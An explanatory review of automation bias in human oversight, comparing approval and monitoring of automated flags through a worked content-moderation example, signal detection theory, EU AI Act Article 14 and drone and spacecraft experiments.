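# Automation bias when people approve every automated flag and when they only monitor the system

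## Approval and monitoring, and the errors each allows

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output without weighing the evidence against it. Much of the early research concerned aircraft cockpits, but the problem arises wherever a person is responsible for catching a machine's mistakes, now including radiology, military control, software and social media moderation. This oversight takes two basic forms. Under approval, nothing happens until a person accepts what the system proposes. Under monitoring, the system acts by itself while a person watches and may stop or reverse its actions.

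Suppose a platform runs a classifier, a program that scores each new post for how likely it is to break the rule against threats. If the score passes a threshold, the classifier flags the post as needing action. It flags "I'm going to kill you", which one friend wrote to another as a joke after losing a video game. Under approval, the post stays up and the flag waits in a queue until a moderator confirms or rejects the removal. Under monitoring, the platform takes the post down at once, and the moderator sees it in a running list of removals and can restore it. If the moderator does nothing, the post stays up under approval but stays down under monitoring.

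### Older names and the ten-level scale

In the NASA report *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) called these two arrangements management by consent and management by exception. Under consent, the automation works towards goals the pilot has set but needs the pilot's agreement before each new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. The Airbus A320, for example, would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot took an enabling action. Under exception, the automation carries out the whole mission unless the pilot objects, as flight management systems of the time could do. More recent writing often calls approval "human in the loop" and monitoring "human on the loop".

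Billings liked consent because it keeps pilots involved and aware of what the aircraft is about to do, and suggested using it to monitor "smart" decision-making systems when those arrived. The report also contains an early version of the main worry about approval, that consent has to be informed and nobody yet knew how to stop it from becoming "perfunctory". In *Automation management strategies pilot preferences and operational experiences*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly favoured management by consent, mostly because it left them in control, though their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. These preferences don't show which arrangement catches more errors. Pilots also consent to a change of flight phase only a handful of times per flight, whereas a moderator might approve flags hundreds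 of times in a shift.

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated undersea machines, introduced the ten-level scale of automation usually used to classify such arrangements. At level 1 the person does the whole job. From level 2 to level 4 the computer does more and more of the work of finding and choosing an action, but carrying it out remains up to the person. At level 5 the computer carries out the action if the person approves. At level 6 it notifies the person and allows time to stop the action before carrying it out. At level 7 it acts first and then informs the person. From level 8 the person learns less and less about what the computer has done, until at level 10 the computer has full control.

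Approval is level 5 and monitoring, in its textbook form, is level 6. If the person stays silent, the system does not act at level 5 but does at level 6. Moderation does not always fit level 6. A platform that removes a post immediately and lets a moderator restore it later is operating at level 7. People tend to call both levels "monitoring", but the difference matters to the person who wrote the post. A veto before removal prevents the harm, while a reversal two days later restores the post after its audience has moved on.

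### Three different errors

Most of the literature sorts the mistakes people make with automation into two kinds. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA on five studies of automation bias, defines a commission error as following an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or despite contradictory information. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. In moderation, a commission error is approving a false flag (a flag on a post that needs no action), and an omission error is overlooking a miss (a violation the classifier never flagged).

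Monitoring adds a case that fits neither definition well. The platform removes the friend's joke, and the moderator sees the removal in the list and leaves it alone. The outcome is the same as if the moderator had approved a false flag, but the behaviour looks more like an omission, since the moderator did nothing and no alert pointed to the mistake. Studies that classify this case differently can be hard to compare, so it is better to count it separately, as letting a wrong action stand.

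The arrangement and what appears on the screen both affect which of these errors a moderator can make and which they can correct.

| Error | Approver who sees only flags | Monitor who sees only removals | Monitor who sees every post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a false flag | Can make it, and can avoid it by rejecting the flag | Does not arise | Does not arise |
| Letting a wrong removal stand | Does not arise | Can make it, and can correct the removal by reversing it | Can make it, and can correct the removal by reversing it |
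| Overlooking an unflagged violation | Cannot correct the miss, because the post never appears | Cannot correct the miss, because the post never appears | Can make it, and can correct the miss by removing the post |

A monitor whose screen lists only removals can no more see the system's misses than an approver whose queue holds only flags. The bottom row is easy to get wrong because monitoring can seem like the broader role, in which a person looks out for anything amiss. A pilot is in a different position, because the cockpit instruments would reveal a fault that the automation failed to detect.

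So an approver could judge every flag correctly and still leave the platform full of threats that the classifier did not recognise. Those threats have to be found in other ways, such as through user reports or regular checks on random samples of unflagged posts. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies the system's behaviour over many cases and retrains or redesigns it. Checking samples for misses is mostly systemic oversight, and a moderator working through a queue has neither the data nor the authority to do it.

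People can also make the opposite mistake, when an approver rejects a correct flag or a monitor restores a post that deserved removal. Someone who distrusts the classifier enough will make few automation bias errors but many of these.

### Compliance, reliance and complacency

Human-factors researchers also distinguish compliance, which is acting when the system raises a flag, from reliance, which is not acting when it doesn't. Someone can show one without the other. For example, a moderator who can see every post might check each flag carefully (low compliance) but never look at unflagged posts (high reliance). An approver who sees only flags has no opportunity to show reliance.

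Research on AI advice uses "reliance" more loosely. *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses "overreliance" for accepting an AI model's recommendation when it is wrong and "underreliance" for ignoring it when it is right. An approver who accepts a false flag is overrelying in this sense, but in the older vocabulary the approver is complying too much.

Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review that tried to bring complacency and automation bias into one model, reports that researchers have typically treated them as separate topics. The two overlap, but calling someone complacent requires knowing how much checking was appropriate. A monitor who opens one removal in twenty is probably complacent if the classifier is wrong a third of the time, but probably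 sensible if it is wrong once in ten thousand. Neither one missed error nor a clean record is enough to judge by, because anyone who checks a sample will miss some errors, and a moderator who never checks anything will look fine as long as the system is right.

### Why agreement is not evidence of bias

Near-constant agreement between reviewers and the machine shows very little on its own, though it is a common complaint about human review. If a classifier is nearly always right, both careful and careless reviewers will nearly always agree with it.

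In a hypothetical example, a classifier sends a moderator 1,000 flags, 50 of which are false. The error prevalence, the share of items shown to the reviewer on which the system is wrong, is 5%. A moderator who approves everything without reading agrees with the classifier 100% of the time and is right 95% of the time. A second moderator reads each post, rejects 40 of the 50 false flags and mistakenly rejects 20 correct ones. This moderator agrees with the classifier 94% of the time and is right 97% of the time. The two moderators look fairly similar on agreement and accuracy, but the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs shown to a reviewer that the reviewer rejects, is 0% for the first and 80% for the second.

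If the classifier improves until only 5 flags in 1,000 are false, a moderator who approves every flag without reading it is right 99.5% of the time. A study or audit therefore has to look at the cases where the system was wrong, which become harder to find as the system improves. It also has to count how many correct flags the moderator rejected, because a moderator who rejected every flag would have a catch rate (the share of false flags rejected) of 100%.

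A low catch rate does not prove automation bias, because some posts are hard to judge. Suppose moderators approve 25 of 50 false flags. Other moderators then judge the same 50 posts without flags, in the same mix of harmless and harmful material, and remove 15. The first group would probably have removed about 15 without the flags too, so the other 10 removals are the effect of automation bias.

Skitka made this comparison in one of the NASA studies. Eighty undergraduates flew simulated flights in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and reported their position as they passed points on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that prompted them when something needed a response. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events, so both groups faced those six unprompted, and the only difference was that the aided group had grown used to prompts. The aided group missed far more of the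 six but did better over all 100 events, so a system can cause automation bias and still be worth having.

The same comparison was not possible for commission errors because the unaided group had no directives to follow. The aid also gave six wrong directives, but Skitka reported how often people obeyed them only as a descriptive baseline. Researchers can make this comparison in moderation by counting how often moderators remove harmless posts with and without a classifier.

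All of this assumes that someone knows the right answer. Skitka's participants knew that their gauges were always accurate, so when the aid contradicted a gauge, the aid was wrong. Few real decisions can be checked this way. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that calling a decision biased presupposes knowing the unbiased outcome. In their hiring example, the maker of a screening tool might count its output as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interview, the ratio is 75% and the tool fails the maker's test, yet a human overseer could reasonably conclude from those seven people that the process was fair. Whether a post is a threat or a joke between friends can be just as debatable. Laux and Ruschemeier add that a single decision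 will rarely be enough to establish bias, which usually requires a series of cases.

### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while those systems are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor its operation, disregard, override or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, which the article describes as automatically relying or over-relying on the system's output. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, this is the only psychological bias the Act names, and to their knowledge no earlier EU law had explicitly named a cognitive bias.

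The Act applies these duties only to systems it classes as high-risk, in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings, so a moderation classifier does not come under Article 14 just because it removes posts. The article still shows how much such rules leave open. An approver disregards an output by rejecting a flag, while a monitor can reverse an output or press a stop button. Article 14 allows both and requires only that oversight be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. It prescribes approval in one case, remote biometric identification, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this two-person check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

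Gaube and colleagues make the same complaint about human oversight in general, which people propose as a safeguard, typically without specifying what it should consist of. The AI Act leaves this choice to the companies that build a system and the organisations that use it, and Laux and Ruschemeier think it divides the work between them badly. The Act explicitly gives the duty to enable awareness of automation bias to the builder, who controls the interface and the instructions. But the organisation using the system sets the reviewers' workload and working environment, which also affect how often they over-rely on the system.

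## What theory predicts for each arrangement

Under Article 14, organisations can usually choose between approval and monitoring. Theories from psychology and engineering that are relevant to this choice cover how much evidence a person needs before overruling a machine, where the person's attention goes, and what happens when the person does nothing. Most were developed for other kinds of work, so an invented example helps show what they imply for moderation.

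Suppose a platform receives 10,000 posts, of which 200 break its rules. Its classifier flags 180 of those, plus 196 harmless posts. If the platform removed every flagged post without human review, it would wrongly remove 196 posts and leave up 20 violations, for a total of 216 errors.

### How much a flag should count

Signal detection theory describes how to decide whether something is present when the evidence is ambiguous. For example, a moderator who reads a post forms an impression of how threatening it is. Real threats seem more threatening than jokes on average, but some jokes seem worse than some threats.

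The theory separates the moderator's sensitivity from their response criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the number of standard deviations between the average impression that violations make and the average that harmless posts make. At a d′ of 0, the moderator is guessing. The response criterion is how strong the impression has to be before the moderator calls a post a violation. With a lower criterion, the moderator catches more threats but also removes more jokes, and a higher one does the reverse. The moderator can miss fewer threats and remove fewer jokes at the same time only by becoming more sensitive.

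Researchers often express the criterion as a ratio, β, which is how many times more likely a violation is than a harmless post to produce evidence of that strength. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the best setting as:

β* = U × (1 − P) / P

P is the probability that the post breaks the rules. U is the harm from a wrong removal divided by the harm from leaving a violation up, with each harm measured against the correct decision. If the two errors are equally bad, U is 1. In that case, a moderator with no classifier on the example platform, where 2% of posts break the rules, should remove a post only if the evidence favours a violation by at least 49 to 1.

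P depends on whether a post is flagged. Of the 376 flagged posts, 180 (48%) are violations, so β* falls to about 1.1. Of the 9,624 unflagged posts, only 20 are violations, so β* rises to 480. A moderator could therefore be right to remove a flagged post and leave up an unflagged one that looks equally suspicious. Being influenced by a flag is a bias only when the flag influences the moderator more than its accuracy warrants.

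Meyer and Kuchar turn this into a measure of trust by taking the gap between the logarithms of the criteria a person uses with and without an alert, and dividing it by the best possible gap. A ratio of 1 means the person gives the system the right weight, and anything higher means too much. The person and system together perform more like the system alone as the ratio grows, and more like the person alone as it shrinks towards zero.

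The theory doesn't predict that people will generally trust machines too much. In the experiments Meyer and Kuchar review, people usually moved their criterion less than they should have, a pattern called "sluggish beta". They gave too little weight to good systems and too much to worthless ones. So a moderator working with a poor classifier is more likely to show automation bias in this sense, while one working with an excellent classifier may overrule it too often.

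There is also a limit to what a second opinion can add. Meyer and Kuchar estimate the best sensitivity that a person and a yes-or-no aid can reach together as:

d′ (combined) ≈ √(d′H² + d′A² − 0.3 × d′H × d′A)

Here d′H is the person's sensitivity and d′A is the aid's. If both are 1, the pair can reach about 1.3. If the aid is at 2 and the person at 1, a more exact calculation gives 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing. These figures are probably too high, because they assume that the person and the aid draw on independent information, which isn't true of a moderator and a classifier reading the same sentence. The moderator adds most by knowing something the classifier doesn't, for example that the sender and the recipient are friends who play video games together.

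*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) measures a person's share of responsibility as the proportion of the uncertainty about their decisions that remains once the system's output is known. The share is 100% for someone who ignores the system and 0% for someone who always follows it. For a person with a d′ of 1 using a system with a d′ of 2.3, the best share is only 12%. Students in that position had a 46% share and were less accurate than the system would have been alone. An approver with the final say over every removal can therefore be right to contribute very little to the decisions.

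### Trusting flags and trusting silence

In signal detection theory, a reviewer has two criteria, one for flagged items and one for unflagged items. Joachim Meyer suggested in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) that these criteria reflect two kinds of trust, compliance and reliance. He developed the idea in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*.

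Ideally, each kind of trust would depend on a different property of the system. Compliance should follow the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct. Reliance should follow the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged items that really need no action. In the example these are:

Positive predictive value = 180 / (180 + 196) = 48%

Negative predictive value = 9,604 / (9,604 + 20) = 99.8%

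Only the first number matters to an approver who sees only flagged posts. A monitor who can see every post has a harder job, because they must be sceptical when the classifier flags a post but trust it almost completely when it doesn't.

People do not seem to keep compliance and reliance separate. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that false alarms weakened both, whereas missed problems weakened only reliance. Participants whose aid raised many false alarms kept checking the gauge even when the aid was silent, although it never missed a fault. Conversely, if engineers removed most of a moderation classifier's false flags, a monitor might also trust unflagged posts more, even though the classifier still missed the same 20 violations.

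### Approving every flag or sampling the stream

Suppose an approver reviews all 376 flags, rejects 60% of the false ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones. Let F be the number of false flags, T the true flags, M the misses, c the catch rate and w the share of true flags wrongly rejected. Then:

Errors under approval = (1 − c) × F + w × T + M

= 0.4 × 196 + 0.05 × 180 + 20 ≈ 107

About 78 of these are wrong removals and 29 are violations left up. The classifier missed 20 of those violations, and the approver rejected correct flags on the other 9.

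Now let the classifier act by itself while a monitor looks at n posts drawn at random from all N, flagged or not. The monitor has the same 60% catch rate, never reverses a correct decision, and looks at 376 posts so that the workload is equal:

Errors under monitoring = (F + M) × (1 − c × n / N)

= 216 × (1 − 0.6 × 376 / 10,000) ≈ 211

The approver removes half of the errors and the monitor removes about 2% of them, mainly because only about eight of the 216 errors reach the monitor. Even a perfect monitor would therefore leave about 208. Of the items the approver sees, 52% are wrong, compared with about 2% of the items the monitor sees.

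How careless would the approver have to be to lose this advantage? Approval and monitoring leave the same number of errors when the approver's catch rate is:

c = (w × T + errors the monitor corrects) / F = (9 + 4.9) / 196 ≈ 7%

An approver at that level rejects 7% of false flags and 5% of true ones, which is barely better than rejecting flags at random. Below about 4.6%, the platform would do better with no review. An approver who accepts every flag without reading it makes no wrongful rejections but leaves all 216 errors in place, slightly more than the monitor leaves.

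The comparison favors the monitor because it assumes no wrongful reversals. The monitor's sample consists mostly of correct decisions, about 368 of them, so even a low rate of wrongful reversals can outweigh the corrections. If the monitor reversed 5% of these correct decisions, that would create 18 new errors while fewer than five were corrected, and total errors would rise to about 230. The monitor reduces total errors only if the rate of wrongful reversals stays below about 1.3%.

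Random sampling is also a crude way to monitor. A monitor who looked only at removals would see far more errors, though none of the violations the classifier missed. But of these reviews, only the random sample lets the platform estimate how many violations the classifier misses.

### Where attention goes

The calculation gives both reviewers a catch rate of 60%. There are reasons to expect the monitor's to be lower.

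The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, by Parasuraman and Manzey, explains both complacency and automation bias through attention. People with several things to do have to ration their attention, and they tend to give less of it to a task that a machine already handles. If the machine is usually right, checking it less has no visible consequences, so they learn to check even less the longer nothing goes wrong. When the machine makes a mistake, they may not be looking, or may look at the evidence without taking it in. Noticing a failure can lead them to resume some of the checking.

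An approver has to deal with each flag to clear the queue, but can press the button without properly reading the post. A monitor can skip the post altogether. If the attention account is right, monitors will mostly overlook errors in posts they never opened, and approvers will mostly overlook errors in posts they opened but barely read. Requiring a click for each item would help with unopened posts but do little about careless reading.

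Reviewers also have less reason to check when checking rarely finds anything. At a 60% catch rate, the approver in the example finds about one false flag in every three flags, while the monitor finds about one error in every 77 posts. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) pooled earlier experiments and found that people checked alarms less, and obeyed them blindly more often, as the share of correct alarms rose. This could equally be complacency or a sensible use of limited time. Either way, the remaining errors are less likely to be checked carefully.

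### Rare errors are easier to miss

People who are actively searching for something also miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues found that misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of searches containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. For someone reviewing an automated system, the target is a mistake by the system, so the relevant figure is the error prevalence. It is 52% for the approver in the example and 2% for the monitor, close to the two ends of Wolfe's experiment.

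*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that even trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect, and that habit sometimes plays a part. People who have answered "absent" many times in a row start to give that answer too quickly. An approver who has pressed "approve" a hundred times could likewise start approving too quickly.

Much of this research uses images that stay on the screen until the viewer moves on, which resembles an approval queue. Monitoring a fast-moving list is more like the older vigilance experiments, which used signals that appeared only briefly, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. Rarity also matters in continuous search. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people looking for two kinds of target missed the rarer kind more often and were slower to spot it.

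The best summary of the evidence is a meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, which covers 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "absent", while their sensitivity did not reliably change. They could still tell targets from other items but wanted more evidence before reporting one. The true shift may be smaller, because effects were larger in the smaller studies, which can be a sign of publication bias.

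Part of this shift is optimal under signal detection theory, since β* rises as the target becomes rarer. The shift becomes a problem when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, as with a weapon in a suitcase. Overlooking a wrongly removed joke does less harm, so a moderator's high criterion for reversing the classifier may be reasonable.

It is less clear whether the effect carries over to moderators. Caruso and colleagues found a larger criterion shift when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. In some experiments where people classified items one at a time without that feedback, they shifted the opposite way, widening a category as its members became rarer. In more applied tasks, such as spotting road hazards, withholding feedback mostly made the usual shift disappear. Judging whether a post is a threat is closer to classification than to searching a picture.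 A moderator who gets no feedback might therefore start to mistake real threats for jokes when false flags are rare.

In the worked example, the prevalence effect would make little difference to the monitor's results. If the monitor's catch rate fell from 60% to 45%, the number of errors left would rise only from 211 to 212, because the monitor sees so few of them. The effect would hurt an approver's results much more, because the approver reviews every false flag.

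### What happens when the classifier improves

Now suppose engineers improve the classifier so that it still flags 180 of the 200 violations but only 2 harmless posts. The new classifier has to be better at telling threats from jokes, because a stricter threshold alone would miss too many violations. Under the usual assumption that the scores of violations and harmless posts form two overlapping bell curves, the old classifier would catch only about 84 violations if its threshold were raised until it flagged just 2 harmless posts.

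The approver's queue now holds 182 flags, of which 1.1% are false, a lower error rate than the random monitor faced with the old classifier. At a 60% catch rate, the approver would find a false flag about once every 150 flags, so the job is now duller than monitoring used to be. Theory therefore predicts that approvers will develop the same habits as monitors.

The next table shows the errors that remain if the catch rate stays at 60%, the approver still wrongly rejects 5% of true flags, and the monitor samples as many posts as the approver reviews.

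| Review | Old classifier: wrong among items seen | Old classifier: errors left | New classifier: wrong among items seen | New classifier: errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 216 | – | 22 |
| Approval of every flag | 52% | 107 | 1.1% | 30 |
| Monitoring of a random sample | 2.2% | 211 | 0.2% | 22 |

With the new classifier, this approver creates more errors than they correct. Rejecting 60% of two false flags corrects about one error, while rejecting 5% of 180 true flags creates nine. To break even, the approver would have to wrongly reject fewer than 0.7% of true flags. Meyer and Kuchar warn that adding a person to a highly accurate system can lower its accuracy.

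If wrongly approving a flag is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, a rational approver would change the old criterion and reject a flag only when the evidence favors the post being harmless by at least 90 to 1. An approver who adopts that standard will agree with the classifier almost every time, much as a careless one would.

The assumption that a wrong removal and a violation left up do equal harm may be false. If a wrong removal did more than about 7.5 times as much harm, the approver's one correction would outweigh the nine new errors. Removing a news report about a massacre because the classifier mislabeled it as a threat could do that much harm, but removing a joke about a video game probably wouldn't.

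### The same flags, reviewed afterwards

So far the approver and the monitor have looked at different posts, so it is hard to tell how much the arrangement itself matters. Suppose the monitor reviews the same 376 flags as the approver, but after the platform has removed the posts. If both have the same catch rate and the same rate of wrongful rejections, both leave 107 errors. Any remaining difference must come from the default (what happens if the reviewer does nothing) or from timing.

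People are drawn to defaults because leaving things alone takes no effort and the existing state can look like the recommended one. They also tend to feel less responsible for harm they allowed than for harm they caused. A moderator who can't decide about a post is therefore likely to leave it up if removal requires their approval, and to leave it down if they only monitor the system's removals.

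Suppose each reviewer leaves a tenth of the flags undecided, with true and false flags equally affected, and judges the rest as before. With the old classifier, approval then leaves about 117 errors and monitoring about 118. The errors affect different people, because approval leaves 71 wrong removals and 46 violations up, while monitoring leaves 90 wrong removals and 28 violations up. A default causes fewer errors when it matches the decision that is more often right. With the new classifier, an undecided flag is almost always correct, so monitoring leaves 29 errors and approval leaves 47.

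This prediction depends on whether the software lets the approver skip a flag. If an ignored flag waits or expires, ignoring it blocks the removal. If the approver has to answer each flag before seeing the next, the easiest response is whichever button they are used to pressing. When that button is "approve", an inattentive approver lets removals through just as an inattentive monitor does, and approval loses the protection its default was supposed to provide.

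Timing matters even when the reviewer eventually gets every case right. With the old classifier, 180 violations stay up while they wait for approval if people approve every flag, and 196 harmless posts stay down until a monitor restores them if people only monitor. If the delays are equal, the choice depends mostly on which error does more harm per hour. With the new classifier, a platform that took a day to clear its approval queue would leave 180 violations up during that time to keep two harmless posts online.

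## Experiments that compare approval with monitoring directly

A clean test would give approvers and monitors the same items, containing the same mistakes, and change only what happens if the person does nothing. Few researchers have run anything close to this. Most of those who have were studying drones, because air forces wanted one operator to supervise several aircraft and needed to know how much the aircraft could safely do without approval. The experiments are small, and some that appear to compare approval with monitoring include only one of them.

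### Drone operators who answered before the deadline

In 2002 Ruff, Narayanan and Draper had 12 operators control one, two or four simulated aircraft, with automation that was right either 100% or 95% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that approval produced better performance than monitoring or manual control. It also produced the best situation awareness, which is the operator's grasp of what is happening and what is about to happen.

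This result favours approval, but it doesn't show that approvers caught more wrong advice. Automation that is 95% reliable is wrong on average once in 20 proposals, so an overall performance score depends mostly on how people handle the 19 correct ones.

Two follow-up experiments by Ruff and four colleagues, published in *HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference* (Vincenzi, 2004), each had 16 participants. The main task closely resembled a moderation queue. The drones' cameras sent back a stream of images, and software drew red boxes around suspected hostile targets. The operator checked the boxes, added or deleted some if necessary, and accepted or rejected the image. Under monitoring, the system processed the image by itself after 40 seconds unless the operator objected. The software was right on 98% of images for some participants and 75% for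 the others.

In the first experiment neither arrangement did consistently better, apparently because the monitors in practice approved images one at a time, as the approvers did. They took about 12 seconds per image, the same as the approvers, so they had nearly always answered long before the system would have acted.

In the second experiment, Ruff's team cut the deadline to 15 seconds in half of the trials. The system then processed 12.4% of the images by itself, compared with 1% under the longer deadline. Performance still did not differ reliably between approval and monitoring. However, monitors worked faster under the short deadline and rated the work harder, while approvers' ratings of difficulty and workload stayed about the same. Ruff's team suspected that monitors felt pressured because a wrong action might go ahead if they were slow. The team had expected monitoring to reduce workload,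 but it seemed to increase it.

The experiment could easily have missed a difference in errors. An operator with four drones had 66 images to check in a 16-minute trial, so the 12.4% that went through without an answer from the operator is about eight images. If the software was wrong on a quarter of those, about two errors per trial went through this way. An effect that small is hard to detect among 16 people, only some of whom used the less reliable software.

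*The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences & Automation Management* (Reynolds, 2009), a master's thesis at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, used the same simulator. Twenty-four students worked in both roles, with software that was right on 80% of images. They were 95.5% accurate as approvers and 95.6% accurate as monitors, and their workload and situation awareness were also about the same. On average they dealt with an image in less than four seconds, although the system would have waited 15, so these monitors too were mostly acting as approvers.

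This null result is more informative than most because each student was compared with themselves. Reynolds's figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy of about two percentage points in either direction. A student who accepted everything would have been about 80% accurate. If the students' only errors were software mistakes they let through, they caught about 78% of the software's mistakes, and their catch rates in the two roles probably differed by no more than about 11 points. These results apply only to people who answer almost every item within seconds.

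Pilots behaved similarly with a far tighter deadline. In *Varying Levels of Automation on UAS Operator Responses to Traffic Resolution Advisories*, Kenny and Fern had six pilots fly a simulated drone through busy airspace around Los Angeles while a collision-avoidance system issued instructions to climb or descend. In the monitoring condition, the drone made the change by itself unless the pilot rejected it within five seconds. The pilots answered 96% of these instructions themselves, in 3.5 seconds on average. They complied with 90% of the instructions, compared with 74% when they had to edit the flight path by hand.

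That is a good argument for automating urgent manoeuvres, but Kenny and Fern's experiment had no approval condition. It also could not test whether a monitor would stop a wrong manoeuvre, because the automation always followed the collision-avoidance instruction.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues on a simulated spacecraft. One version of an automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Another also carried out the repairs unless the operator vetoed them before a deadline. People with the veto spent more time checking the diagnoses and managed better when the aid later failed completely.

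Manzey and colleagues caution that the two groups were under different time pressure. The veto period had a fixed length, so operators gained nothing by answering early and could use the time to check. An approver working through a queue has a reason to hurry, because each answer shortens the queue. How carefully monitors check compared with approvers may therefore depend on details such as the length of the veto period and whether fast answers are rewarded.

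### Vetoing weapon release

Cummings and Mitchell reported automation bias among monitors in an experiment with higher simulated stakes. Twelve participants supervised four drones that were attacking a list of targets, with three participants at each of four levels of automation:

- **Manual:** operators saw the attack schedule as a table of text.
- **Passive:** they saw the schedule as a graphical timeline.
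- **Active:** the timeline also warned of busy periods ahead and recommended which attacks to postpone.
- **Super-active:** the computer armed and fired the weapons, and a box on the screen let the operator veto each action for up to 30 seconds beforehand.

Operators at the first three levels armed and fired the weapons themselves. Every operator completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected events and a busier one with 13.

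Some of those events were cancellations, in which a chat message announced that a target was no longer on the list. The researchers counted a wrong strike if a drone attacked it anyway. A monitor had to notice the message and intervene to prevent the strike, whereas an operator at the other levels only had to refrain from firing. If it matters whether the system fires by default, monitors should have made more of these errors.

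The participants made eight wrong strikes, seven of them in the busier session. Monitors made more wrong strikes than operators at the passive and active levels. Cummings and Mitchell infer that monitors were content to leave the firing to the computer and did not check it against the updated orders.

This explanation does not fit the manual operators, who also made more wrong strikes than the two middle groups. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), a longer technical report on the same experiment, lists the manual and super-active levels together as the worst on this measure. Manual operators fired every weapon themselves, so they could not have left the firing to the computer. Their table did show them what to do next and when, but the two middle groups had the same basic information.

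The technical report suggests another possible explanation. Manual operators and monitors were both slower than the other groups to answer questions in the chat window, which the researchers used to measure spare mental capacity. The cancellations arrived in the same window, and both groups may have had less attention left for them, the manual operators because they had to piece the schedule together from a table, and the monitors because keeping track of actions they were not carrying out took extra effort. If so, the wrong strikes had more to do with workload than with trust in the computer.

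With only three people at each of the four levels, the experiment was too small to settle the matter. Wrong strikes did not differ significantly between the levels (p = 0.878), but a significant difference was unlikely to show up in so small a sample. Even if all three monitors had made more wrong strikes than all three people at another level, an exact rank test comparing those two groups would have given p = 0.1, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

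The p-value of 0.878 does not show that the levels were equally safe, because the experiment gave participants few chances to make a wrong strike. Each participant had about three in the busier session, so each level had about nine. Even if a level had no wrong strikes in nine independent chances, its true rate could be as high as one in three. The results are therefore compatible with anything from no automation bias among monitors to severe bias.

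The evidence for an effect of workload is stronger, because all 12 people worked in both sessions. They made seven wrong strikes out of about 36 chances in the busier session, and one out of about 24 in the quieter session. The difference in the number of wrong strikes was significant (p = 0.034), but it is partly because the busier session had more chances.

In the busier session, the active level had the lowest overall mission score, and the monitors scored significantly higher. This does not show that monitoring is better than approval, because the experiment had no approval condition. Cummings and Mitchell compare their active level to the management by consent that Ruff's group had found superior in 2002, but the computer at the active level never asked for consent to fire. It only recommended changes to the schedule, which puts it at about level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, while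 approval is level 5.

The low scores at the active level came from how operators tried to reschedule attacks. They could ask headquarters for a postponement, which it was very likely to grant 15 minutes ahead but certain to refuse at the last moment. The computer highlighted busy periods far in the future, and operators became so absorbed in rearranging the schedule that they neglected what the drones were doing at the time. They also kept asking for delays when they had almost no chance of getting them. The low scores are therefore a warning about decision aids that draw attention to distant problems, and have little to do with approving a machine's proposals.

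Monitors also scored highest on understanding the current situation, which would be hard to explain if they were simply inattentive. But even this result is uncertain, because the two accounts of the experiment describe the measure differently. Cummings and Mitchell say the scores came from questions asked through the chat window, whereas Mitchell and colleagues say they discarded the answers as a measure of awareness and used an observer's ratings instead.

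### Approving a wrong diagnosis

Manzey and colleagues had no monitoring condition in their own experiments, but they measured how often people approved a wrong proposal. In the first experiment, they also measured how often people with no aid got the same case wrong, so automation bias can be separated from the difficulty of the task.

In that experiment, 56 engineering students looked after a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, they had to identify the fault and order the right repair while keeping the oxygen and other conditions stable. One group worked without help. The other three each had an aid that diagnosed the fault. The first aid left the student to plan and carry out the response. The second also listed the necessary actions, which the student carried out. The third carried out the whole response itself once the student had confirmed the diagnosis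 and the plan, so it was an approval system in the strict sense.

The researchers warned the students that the aids were not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis by clicking to open the relevant readings. The aids then gave 18 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

| Group | Students | Followed the wrong diagnosis, or got the fault wrong unaided |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 14 | 1 (7%) |
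| Diagnosis only | 14 | 6 (43%) |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 14 | 7 (50%) |
| Approval | 14 | 5 (36%) |

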